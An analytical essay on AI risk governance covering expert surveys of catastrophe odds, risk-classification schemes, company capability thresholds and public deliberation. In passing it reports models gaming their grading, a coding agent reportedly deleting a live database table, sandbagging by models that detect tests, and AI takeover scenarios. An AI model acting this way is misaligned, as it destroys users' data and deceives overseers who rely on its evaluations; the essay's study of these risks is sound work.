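*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts answered anonymously in three rounds between September and November 2025, and could revise their ratings after seeing others' ratings and reasons. They judged severity only for risks they knew about, so 34 to 163 people rated each one. For each risk they rated, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years.

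The highest level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or an equivalent harm such as the global collapse of democracy. The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if governments and companies added no new safeguards. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed at 5% or more.

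| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new safeguards | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons and cyberattacks** | 21% | 12% |
| **AI pursuing its own goals** | About 17% | 9% |
| **Concentration of power** | 18% | 11% |

These estimates include disasters far smaller than human extinction, on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, which did more than $100 billion of damage. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their scale may not treat different harms equally, since lasting authoritarian rule might belong in the same category as a disaster that killed more than 100 million people.

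Estimates for larger disasters are lower. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions of disaster, in one case 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Forecasters in one tournament gave extinction from AI about a 3% chance this century. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

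An average can conceal how far experts disagree. Suppose 75 members of a panel put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the other 25 put it at 65%. The average is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 25%, but no member's estimate falls in that range. Saeri and colleagues give a similar interval for weapons and cyberattacks, 15% to 27.5%, which also describes the average rather than the range of opinion. They found that experts differed sharply over how likely catastrophe is, especially for risks without historical precedents.

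The panel may also have been more worried than AI experts in general. Some members nominated themselves, and only 163 of the 826 people invited completed the survey. The members were specialists in AI risk, and the researchers did not require them to have a record of accurate forecasting. The results are better evidence that many informed people take catastrophe seriously than of how likely it is.

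According to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high. He fears that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to transform society and to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research but do not assume this leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence.

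### Odds, test results and tolerance

Christiano and Kapoor's team disagree largely about what will happen and how soon, while other experts disagree about what has already happened. One member of the Saeri panel described a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software) that had reportedly deleted a table from a company's live database. The expert counted this as an AI pursuing its own goal because the agent was carrying out a step in a plan it had made. Another member attributed such harm to human values built into the model and denied that AI has goals of its own.

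Two analysts could accept the same complete record of what an AI agent did and still disagree about whether it was a small loss of control or an ordinary software fault. This is interpretative ambiguity in Renn's sense. The disagreement also affects risk estimates, because analysts who count such incidents as losses of control have a growing record to study, while those who dismiss them have almost none.

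People also disagree about how much danger to accept. Saeri and colleagues write that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, citing American guidelines for dams. But the IRGC makes tolerability depend partly on benefits and on society's values, so a limit for dams doesn't automatically apply to AI. Some people might accept more danger from AI than from dams because it could cure diseases, while others might accept less because it could cause extinction.

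Saeri and colleagues similarly separate facts from values. They describe disagreement about who is exposed to AI risks as largely empirical, and disagreement about who is responsible for them as largely normative. For example, more data would not settle whether a company that only rents out computing power should be responsible for harm done by its customers' AI systems.

Applied to each danger separately, the IRGC's definitions suggest these classes:

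| Danger | Main class | Parts that belong in another class |
|---|---|---|
| **Help with biological weapons** | Uncertain | How much a model helps a beginner (complex); who may use such models (ambiguous) |
| **Loss of control** | Uncertain | What counts as an early case (ambiguous) |
| **Concentration of power** | Ambiguous | The chance of a dictatorship that relies on AI (uncertain) |

### Help with biological weapons

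Readers can infer little about biological weapons from the panel's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, because the category ranges from state programmes for autonomous weapons to lone attackers with ordinary AI tools. Researchers can study one part of the problem directly by measuring how much a model helps a beginner in a laboratory.

Suppose 8 out of 100 beginners with an AI model manage to grow a harmless virus, compared with 4 out of 100 who have only a search engine. If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. One reader may conclude that the trial found no effect, and another that AI may have doubled the danger. A trial ten times as large would probably settle this, so the question is suitable for experts.

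The overall risk also depends on how many people try to make a weapon. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting an epidemic and AI doubles that chance. The yearly chance of an epidemic then rises from 0.01% to 0.02% if there is one attempt a year, and from about 1% to about 2% if there are 100. Nobody can reliably count secret attempts, and better AI may encourage more of them. Renn likewise classed terrorism as uncertain.

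Almost everyone agrees that a deliberate epidemic would be intolerable, so normative ambiguity concerns the remedy more than the harm. Precaution favours reversible decisions, and a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers but cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. Yet limits on downloads, or on questions about viruses, would also hinder honest biologists, and people who agree about the danger can disagree about whether that burden is fair.

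### Loss of control

Experts disagree about how loss of control over AI would happen, as well as how likely it is. One member of the Saeri panel expected that by 2030 AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours. In this expert's view, a system with the wrong goals could then carry out a long attack on critical infrastructure, and its developers might not detect the problem in time. Another member expected smaller economic and social harms from many narrow systems, each pursuing a goal such as profit or user engagement.

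These experts would list different possible outcomes even before assigning probabilities. For now, "uncertain" is a better IRGC class for the risk than "complex". The IRGC calls a risk complex if ordinary research can trace its causes, but there are no past AI takeovers to learn from, and developers may replace a model before researchers have finished studying it.

The WBGU's older scheme would require an official to take a more definite position, because it sorts risks into types by how probable and how harmful they are.

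| Belief about loss of control | WBGU type | First priority |
|---|---|---|
| **Probable and catastrophic, but neglected** | Cassandra | Strengthen long-term responsibility |
| **Improbable but catastrophic** | Damocles | Reduce the possible damage |
| **Catastrophic, with an unknown probability** | Cyclops | Find out the probability |
| **Unknown in both probability and damage** | Pythia | Take precautions |
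| **Slight, but frightening** | Medusa | Build public confidence |

Christiano's warning comes closest to Cassandra, but three years is short for that type, and without a long delay Klinke and Renn would expect a ban or a substitute. The tournament forecasters' 3% would fit Damocles, if 3% counts as low. Someone who thinks that AI cannot have goals and that talk of a takeover only frightens people would choose Medusa. The view of Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan does not fit any type well. Their emphasis on resilience matches the second priority for Damocles, but they do not describe the danger as a rare accident.

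As with the water pipes, an official who classified frontier AI risk as either Cassandra or Medusa would be taking a side in the dispute, and asking someone neutral to choose leads to the same regress.

Classing an AI takeover as "uncertain" under the IRGC's scheme lets talks begin without either camp having to accept the other's estimate of its probability. For uncertain risks, the IRGC would involve affected groups but not the wider public. Because a takeover would affect everyone, this procedure would need nearly as many people as the one for ambiguous risks.

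### Concentration of power

The Delphi study's full name for this risk includes the "unfair distribution of benefits", so experts had to judge what was fair before estimating how likely the harm was. Two experts could both expect three companies to earn most of the income from AI and still give very different answers. One might see that income as a reward for investment, which taxes can redistribute, while the other might see it as giving the companies more power than any democracy should allow. Better forecasts of the companies' income would not resolve this disagreement, which is why the risk is mainly ambiguous.

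Few people would defend the extreme case, a permanent dictatorship that used AI to control its citizens, so the main question is whether AI makes one more likely. Saeri and colleagues cite the argument that power is widely shared today partly because economies and governments need people's work, thinking and consent. Strikes, consumer choices and votes might lose some of their force if AI replaced much of this. Researchers can investigate parts of that argument, for example by studying countries whose governments rely on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens' work. But such comparisons are loose, and the probability of such a dictatorship would remain uncertain.

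A measure against one danger can increase another. Keeping the most capable biology models inside a few closely supervised companies might make biological weapons harder to build, but it would give those companies more power. Releasing the models freely would spread that power more widely, along with the danger of biological weapons. A group that discussed only biological weapons could therefore reasonably choose a policy that a group discussing concentration of power would reject.

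The Saeri panel considered users and the public most vulnerable to AI risks, but thought developers of general-purpose AI and governments should have the main responsibility for dealing with those risks. This makes sense because developers and governments have the means to act, but they are also the most likely to gain power if everyone else relies on them for protection.

### Opinion polls and public concern

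In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of American adults, including majorities of both main parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

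A social scientist could begin a concern assessment with these results, but they leave out much of what the IRGC says it should cover: what people value, how institutions and the media shape their concerns, and whether unequal benefits could cause conflict. Someone who says that AI is developing too fast may be thinking of extinction, a lost job or a child's homework. Two people may both be "very concerned" even if one puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 1 in 2.

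These headline figures also do not show what people would give up for slower development, such as earlier access to a new medicine, or whom they would trust to enforce it. Most describe Americans, although the dangers are global. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* covers 32 countries and found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America, but these general feelings reveal little about how people see any particular danger.

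A more useful survey could ask people to suppose experts agreed that the chance of extinction from AI was one in a million, and then ask whether AI was still developing too fast. Evidence about extinction could not resolve the objections of those who said yes, so researchers could ask them whether they were concerned about work, fairness, control or something else.

When Saeri and colleagues asked the whole panel of experts to name their three greatest concerns, excessive reliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked twentieth for severity. The researchers suggest that the severity scale may have missed something the experts cared about, or that risks outside the experts' own fields were more prominent in their minds.

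### Whether evidence could end the dispute

Much of the dispute over catastrophe could be factual even among people with different values. Suppose one person would accept up to a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe in return for AI's benefits, and another at most 1 in 10,000. Both would refuse if the true chance were 1 in 10, and both would accept if it were 1 in a million. Their values would lead them to different decisions only if the chance lay between their two limits, for example at 1 in 1,000.

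Experts find it difficult to agree on how likely an AI catastrophe is. For *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) brought together 22 people with opposing views. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would do most to change their minds. Neither group moved much towards the other, and they expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point.

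Waiting to see whether a forecast comes true is also a slow way to settle the disagreement. Suppose Christiano's "high risk" means a 50% chance of takeover within three years, and a sceptic puts it at 1%. An observer who initially considers the two estimates equally likely to be correct should, after three years without a takeover, still give Christiano's about a one in three chance. Experiments on whether training teaches models to game their grading could change opinions faster, because they would test his reasons directly.

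Some disputes over values would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. People have to decide what counts as harm before they can estimate it. The Delphi study's ten areas of harm did not include harm to AI systems themselves, so experts found the questions about AI welfare hard to answer, and Saeri and colleagues left those ratings out of their main charts. More evidence about what AI systems experience, if anything, would help, but people would still have to decide how much that experience should count.

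Disagreement about biological weapons is therefore the most likely to be mainly about facts, because nearly everyone wants to avoid the same outcome. Disagreement about loss of control can also reasonably be seen as mainly factual as long as estimates range from a fraction of a percent to 20% or more, since few people would accept a 20% chance of extinction. Disagreement about the concentration of power is the least likely to be mainly factual, because people who agreed on every forecast could still want different limits on what a company or government may control.

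## Capability thresholds in AI safety policy, 2023 to 2026

AI developers have to decide which models to release while experts still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Most leading companies use capability thresholds, which are levels of measured or expected AI ability at which a developer has said stronger safeguards apply. Anthropic published its first policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI (2023) followed in December. Twelve companies published such policies after a 2024 summit in Seoul.

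### From a dangerous ability to a safeguard

A developer first names an ability that could lead to severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three: helping with biological and chemical weapons, enabling cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. To qualify, an ability must have a plausible route to severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure it. The harm must also be one that older tools could not cause, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

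The developer then describes a threshold and tests for it. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, so that refusals do not hide what it can do. They start with automated tests, having decided in advance what score would suggest that the model has reached the threshold. They can follow up with laboratory studies or ask experts to try to misuse the model. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because users may later find ways to get more out of it.

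OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group compares the results with the threshold and considers other evidence, so a test score alone does not determine whether a model has reached it. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its users or restricting access. At the "Critical" threshold, safeguards must also be in place during development, and OpenAI says it would halt further development until it had specified adequate ones.

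Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has similar thresholds.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Known biological or chemical weapons** | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and use them | High: gives such people meaningful help in creating them |
| **New biological or chemical weapons** | Replaces the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need | Critical: lets an expert develop one, or makes a weapon without human help |
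| **AI research** | Replaces all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of progress | Critical: outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies and found that only Google DeepMind covered all four main risk areas they looked for: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research.

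These policies require an ability to be measurable, which keeps many value disputes out of them. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 because persuasion did not meet the criteria, and now handles it through usage rules and monitoring. No test of a model could show, for example, whether AI companies have too much power. Anthropic cites disruption of the global balance of power as a reason for its AI research threshold, but it measures the pace of research, not who gains from it.

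### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, while a risk threshold combines the probability and severity of harm. For example, a regulator could set a risk threshold by saying that no model may add more than 0.1% to the yearly chance of an attack that kills over 1,000 people.

Suppose 20 groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and a model raises each group's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The model has crossed any reasonable capability threshold. Without safeguards, it adds about 20 × 0.00009, or 0.18%, to the yearly chance of an attack, which is over the regulator's limit. If safeguards stop 95% of the groups from using it, it adds only 0.009%. But if 1,000 groups a year try, the same model with the same safeguards adds about 0.45%, which is over the limit. Because the number of attempts is unknown, a company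 can apply the capability threshold with much more confidence than the risk threshold.

Legislators and companies have put numbers on severity, though they disagree widely about where severe harm begins.

| Source | Harm |
|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident |
| **New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in 2025** | Death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage |
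| **OpenAI's Preparedness Framework** | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
| **Anthropic's threshold for new weapons** | Consequences comparable to Covid-19 or worse |

New York later amended its law to closely match California's, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's law applies to any "foreseeable and material risk" of such an incident. It doesn't specify how likely an incident must be for the risk to count as material, so companies still have to judge that themselves.

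Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define tiers of risk, at least partly by what a model can do, and must also estimate the probability and severity of harm. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet the European and Californian requirements. According to the framework, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but the framework's tiers describe abilities and set no maximum probability. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

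### Whether thresholds make an ambiguous risk look calculable

A critic could use the IRGC's classes to argue that these policies treat an ambiguous risk as a calculable one. The policies' tests and thresholds resemble the dose limits of food toxicology, but their important terms leave much to judgement. Anthropic must decide when help is "significant", and OpenAI when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. In AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic of AI companies' safety policies objected that OpenAI generally does not specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and that the framework is therefore not much of a commitment.

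The choice of baseline can also hide a value judgement. Suppose 4% of beginners can grow a virus with the tools of 2021, 6% can do so with AI models already on the market, and 8% can with a new model. The new model doubles the success rate compared with 2021 tools, but raises it by only a third compared with existing models. Which comparison is right depends on whether a company should be held responsible for a danger that other companies' products have already created, a question that more testing would not answer.

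### The biology thresholds and a laboratory trial

Anthropic first applied its stronger biology safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had reached the capability threshold but could no longer rule it out. By September 2026, it was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the threshold for known weapons, according to its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*. In November, it judged that its strongest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the threshold for new ones. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

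*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested how much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use the internet with or without AI models. Together, their tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic code. Of the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the results of individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6 times.

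Anthropic acted because it could not rule out that its 2025 models were dangerous, and the trial does not rule this out either, since its range includes a more than twofold increase. The trial would be evidence against a calculation that the models were dangerous, but Anthropic had not made one. The trial is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable. Any attempt to settle the question by experiment has this problem, because developers can release several new models in the time it takes to run a trial and publish the results.

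The critic is partly right, because two people could accept the estimate of 1.4 and still disagree about whether it amounts to significant help. Renn calls this kind of disagreement interpretative ambiguity. How it is settled matters to biologists, because a model may refuse to answer their legitimate questions. Anthropic reduces this burden by exempting some trusted users from its filters, though Anthropic itself decides which users qualify.

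### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is harder to test. One way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice its earlier rate, provided that automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. In Anthropic's example, the computing power developers use and the efficiency of their methods each triple every year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

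Anthropic has repeatedly had trouble applying this kind of threshold. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like. In April it clarified that it meant doubling the rate of progress, not its researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if AI only kept progress steady, for instance by doubling a rate that would otherwise have fallen by half.

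On 5 November 2026, the independent evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI's help with research. Five days later, in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

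Acting on an expectation makes sense when waiting for proof could leave too little time to prepare, but it also makes the decision harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could speed up other developers. The policy also does not specify how probable a doubling must be before the company "expects" it. If its forecasters put the chance at 30%, a cautious reader could consider that enough, while another could insist on more than 50%. The choice depends on how much risk of acting too late is tolerable.

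If the threshold is crossed, Anthropic plans to strengthen security, keep central records of all critical AI development work and check its models' behaviour more thoroughly. It also requires an outside review if it removes important information from the public version of its risk report. It commits to delaying development in only a few situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model and it cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

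### Perplexity as a shared limit

OpenAI has proposed a measure that involves less judgement. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. A tester gives the model a passage and records the probability it assigned to each word, or part of a word, that actually came next. If these probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then

Perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product would be 1/64 and the perplexity would be 4. This is the same uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely words each time. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

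Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use perplexity to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. OpenAI published some of its own measurements with the proposal. Eight days later, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). If those steps were measured by perplexity, a developer would need to show adequate safeguards before training a model below an agreed perplexity.

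Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This training can make a model much better at writing software or planning without making it better at predicting text.

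Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated this gap using models that anyone can download. Among models that reached the same perplexity in initial training, scores on a general index of ability still rose 52% as fast as those of the best downloadable models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the best models gained 10 points a year, models held at a fixed perplexity would gain about 5. Ivanov was unsure whether the result would hold for the leading companies' private models. If developers responded to a limit as Kaplan expects, the limit would slow progress by less than half.

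*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed perplexity as a good candidate for one measure among several, a more modest role than a threshold. Companies could agree on a model's perplexity score more easily than on whether it gives "significant help" with a weapon, but the score is a much weaker indicator of danger. They would also need some other basis for deciding where to set the threshold.

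### Stand-ins for an unknown probability

The best defence of capability thresholds is that they are not meant to measure probability. A model's ability to help with a weapon can be used in place of a probability estimate, as a chemical's persistence is in Renn's advice on uncertain risks. Testers can examine that ability before anyone has caused harm and without knowing how many people will try to cause it.

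Companies have used their thresholds in this way. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical abilities in a forthcoming model called Astra. OpenAI's governance framework says the company has treated models as crossing a threshold without direct evidence that they had. A company that relied on a calculated risk would have had no figure to act on. The charge of false calculation is therefore weak for biological weapons and loss of control, which are mainly uncertain risks.

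However, capability is a less reliable proxy than persistence (how slowly a chemical breaks down), because a model may detect that it is being tested and deliberately do worse. OpenAI calls this "sandbagging" and says it would respond by changing the test or assuming a cautious upper limit for the model's capability. Safeguards also affect the risk without changing the model's capability, so a capability threshold can show when a company needs safeguards but not whether they are sufficient.

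### How the frameworks score

Stelling's team at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, compared the twelve companies' frameworks with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They first published the rating in December 2025 and later revised it. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria. In the latest version, overall scores run from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33%, Google DeepMind at 20% and a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would score 51%.

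All twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. This may be partly because the researchers wanted companies to state tolerance as a probability and severity of harm, which the IRGC would not expect anyone to do reliably for an uncertain risk. But the researchers also gave credit for tolerance expressed in words, such as a scenario the company would not accept, so uncertainty does not fully excuse the low scores.

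The governance results are more informative, because a company can say who may stop a release without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. The median governance score was 20%, while a company that combined the best existing practices would score 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

Stelling and colleagues rated companies' written policies rather than their practices, and a different team might have scored some passages differently. They assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, so the scores do not cover its February 2026 rewrite. SaferAI had helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24%.

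### Who accepts the remaining risk

At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, decides whether the danger remaining after tests and safeguards is tolerable. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership appoints its members and can decide without the group. The board may reverse a decision.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether to release a model, and the company publishes why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, must also approve if the decision depends largely on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' models. Outside reviewers can publish criticism but cannot block a release.

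Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. An earlier version allowed the company to release a model that had passed a capability threshold only if the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic now lists some of its strictest standards as recommendations for the whole industry, which it cannot promise to follow alone. It reasons that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. OpenAI also allows itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without them, provided this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI's safeguards remain stronger than the competitor's.

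These may be sensible responses to competition, but they change how much danger the public has to accept, and the companies making the decision profit from the release. The IRGC recommends giving affected groups a formal part in decisions about uncertain risks, but neither company does this. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its framework, but companies write those frameworks themselves, and Anthropic issued five new versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

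Anthropic thinks that third parties should ultimately determine whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. Independent experts could check whether a company's tests and safeguards support its conclusions. If those experts alone also decided how much danger to accept, that decision would still rest with a small group.

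## Public deliberation and the speed of AI development, 2023 to 2026

Letting more people decide how much danger to accept takes time, and a developer may release its next model before they finish. In 2026, Anthropic released new leading models at least four times: Claude Opus 4.6 in February, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by June, Opus 5.5 in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Its rivals also released models between those dates.

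### How long a public decision takes

The European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience held the last of its three sessions in November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*. The panel lasted three months and had about 150 members, according to AiSeek's *Citizens' panel delivers 23 recommendations on democratic resilience* (2026). A three-month panel that began when Opus 5.5 came out would still have been meeting when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. Organisers also need time beforehand to recruit a representative group and find witnesses both sides accept.

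| Process | Start and end | Time |
|---|---|---|
| **European citizens' panel** | First to last session, 2026 | 3 months |
| **California's public consultation on AI** | May to October 2026 | 5 months |
| **California's SB 53** | Introduced January 2025, signed September 2025 | 9 months |
| **Irish assembly and referendum on abortion** | November 2016 to May 2018 | 18 months |
| **EU AI Act** | Proposed April 2021, in force August 2024 | 39 months |

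In September 2026, the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights warned in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that AI was developing so fast that it could leave governments behind. The government then had two months just to reply. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

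The shortage of time hinders public deliberation more than government action, because governments can move quickly when they do not consult the public. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models returned on 1 July.

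### Choosing between haste and paralysis

In 2017, the IRGC listed two opposite errors among the failures of stakeholder involvement. One is "paralysis by analysis", in which organisers include so many people that nobody reaches a decision. The other is time pressure that cuts a deliberation short or weakens it. The IRGC did not rank them, and it also warned against knee-jerk decisions in response to public pressure.

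The IRGC also counts delay as a failure when waiting makes matters worse, and it wants critical decisions about uncertain risks to stay reversible. This suggests that an official could take a reversible protective step at once and hold the discussion afterwards, but should hold the discussion first if the step is irreversible.

The British government waited too long to act during the mad cow disease epidemic. Out of concern for the industry, it delayed by five weeks a ban on feeding cattle the remains of other animals. According to the IRGC, the disease had cost the government £4.4 billion by 2001, and 165 people had died of the human form by September 2009. Weak enforcement and false reassurance also contributed, so nobody can attribute those losses to the delay. But the government could have imposed the ban immediately and lifted it if the suspicion about the feed had proved wrong.

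Inclusive talks can also be fairly quick. The IRGC credits the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, to negotiations that included industry, scientists and politicians. It counts only two years from the discovery that the chemicals were responsible to the signing. That understates how long the process took, because chemists had published the warning in 1974 and people had been arguing about it since.

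### Deliberation on AI so far

Companies and governments have asked groups of citizens about AI several times since 2023.

| Exercise | Participants | Timing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project** | About 1,000 Americans | 2023 | Principles for training an experimental model |
| **Meta and Stanford University** | About 1,500 people in four countries | October 2023 | Views on how chatbots should behave |
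| **Belgian citizens' panel** | 60 people | Three weekends, February to April 2024 | Nine messages about the EU's role in AI |
| **Taiwan's assembly on online fraud** | About 450 people | One day, March 2024 | Support for a law that passed in July |
| **Engaged California** | Any resident | May to October 2026 | A report to the state government |

Participants in Anthropic's exercise voted more than 38,000 times on 1,127 statements about how an AI model should behave. The company trained one small model on the principles that won broad support and another on its own principles. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The exercise had a small effect on Anthropic's commercial products. In 2024, the company added a principle on disability rights from the exercise to those it used for its Claude 3 models.

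Taiwan's assembly is the best evidence that deliberation can keep up with events. The digital ministry, under Audrey Tang, sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and chose participants from those who replied. They discussed fake celebrity advertisements, many of them made with AI, and strongly favoured holding online platforms responsible. The legislature passed a law to that effect four months later. However, the question was narrow and concerned fraud, which hardly anyone defends.

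California opened its exercise to every resident, so the participants chose themselves, as they had in Britain's GM Nation? debate. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the most support: holding companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. The governor's office expects the recommendations to guide policy, but California had passed SB 53, its main law on frontier AI, a year earlier.

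None of these exercises let participants decide whether a company could release a model or how much risk of catastrophe to accept. The Citizens' Track on AI wants deliberation to go further and campaigns to make citizens' assemblies part of international AI governance. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, points out that polls show only broadly which rules people want, which is one reason for the interest in assemblies.

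### A model that might help make a virus

Suppose a company finishes an AI model on 1 March. The model plans laboratory work better than earlier models, and the company cannot rule out that the model would help a beginner make a dangerous virus. The company wants to offer the model online from 1 April and publish a downloadable version on 1 June. Hospitals expect the online model to save 100 lives a month through earlier diagnosis. A rival will release a similar model on 1 July.

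Experts can test how much the model helps a beginner, but the public also has an interest in who may use it and how much danger is justified by the benefits to hospitals. At least three approaches would allow for public discussion of these questions, including slowing the technology's development, agreeing on rules before the model exists, and releasing it provisionally and then reviewing the decision.

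### Slowing development

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

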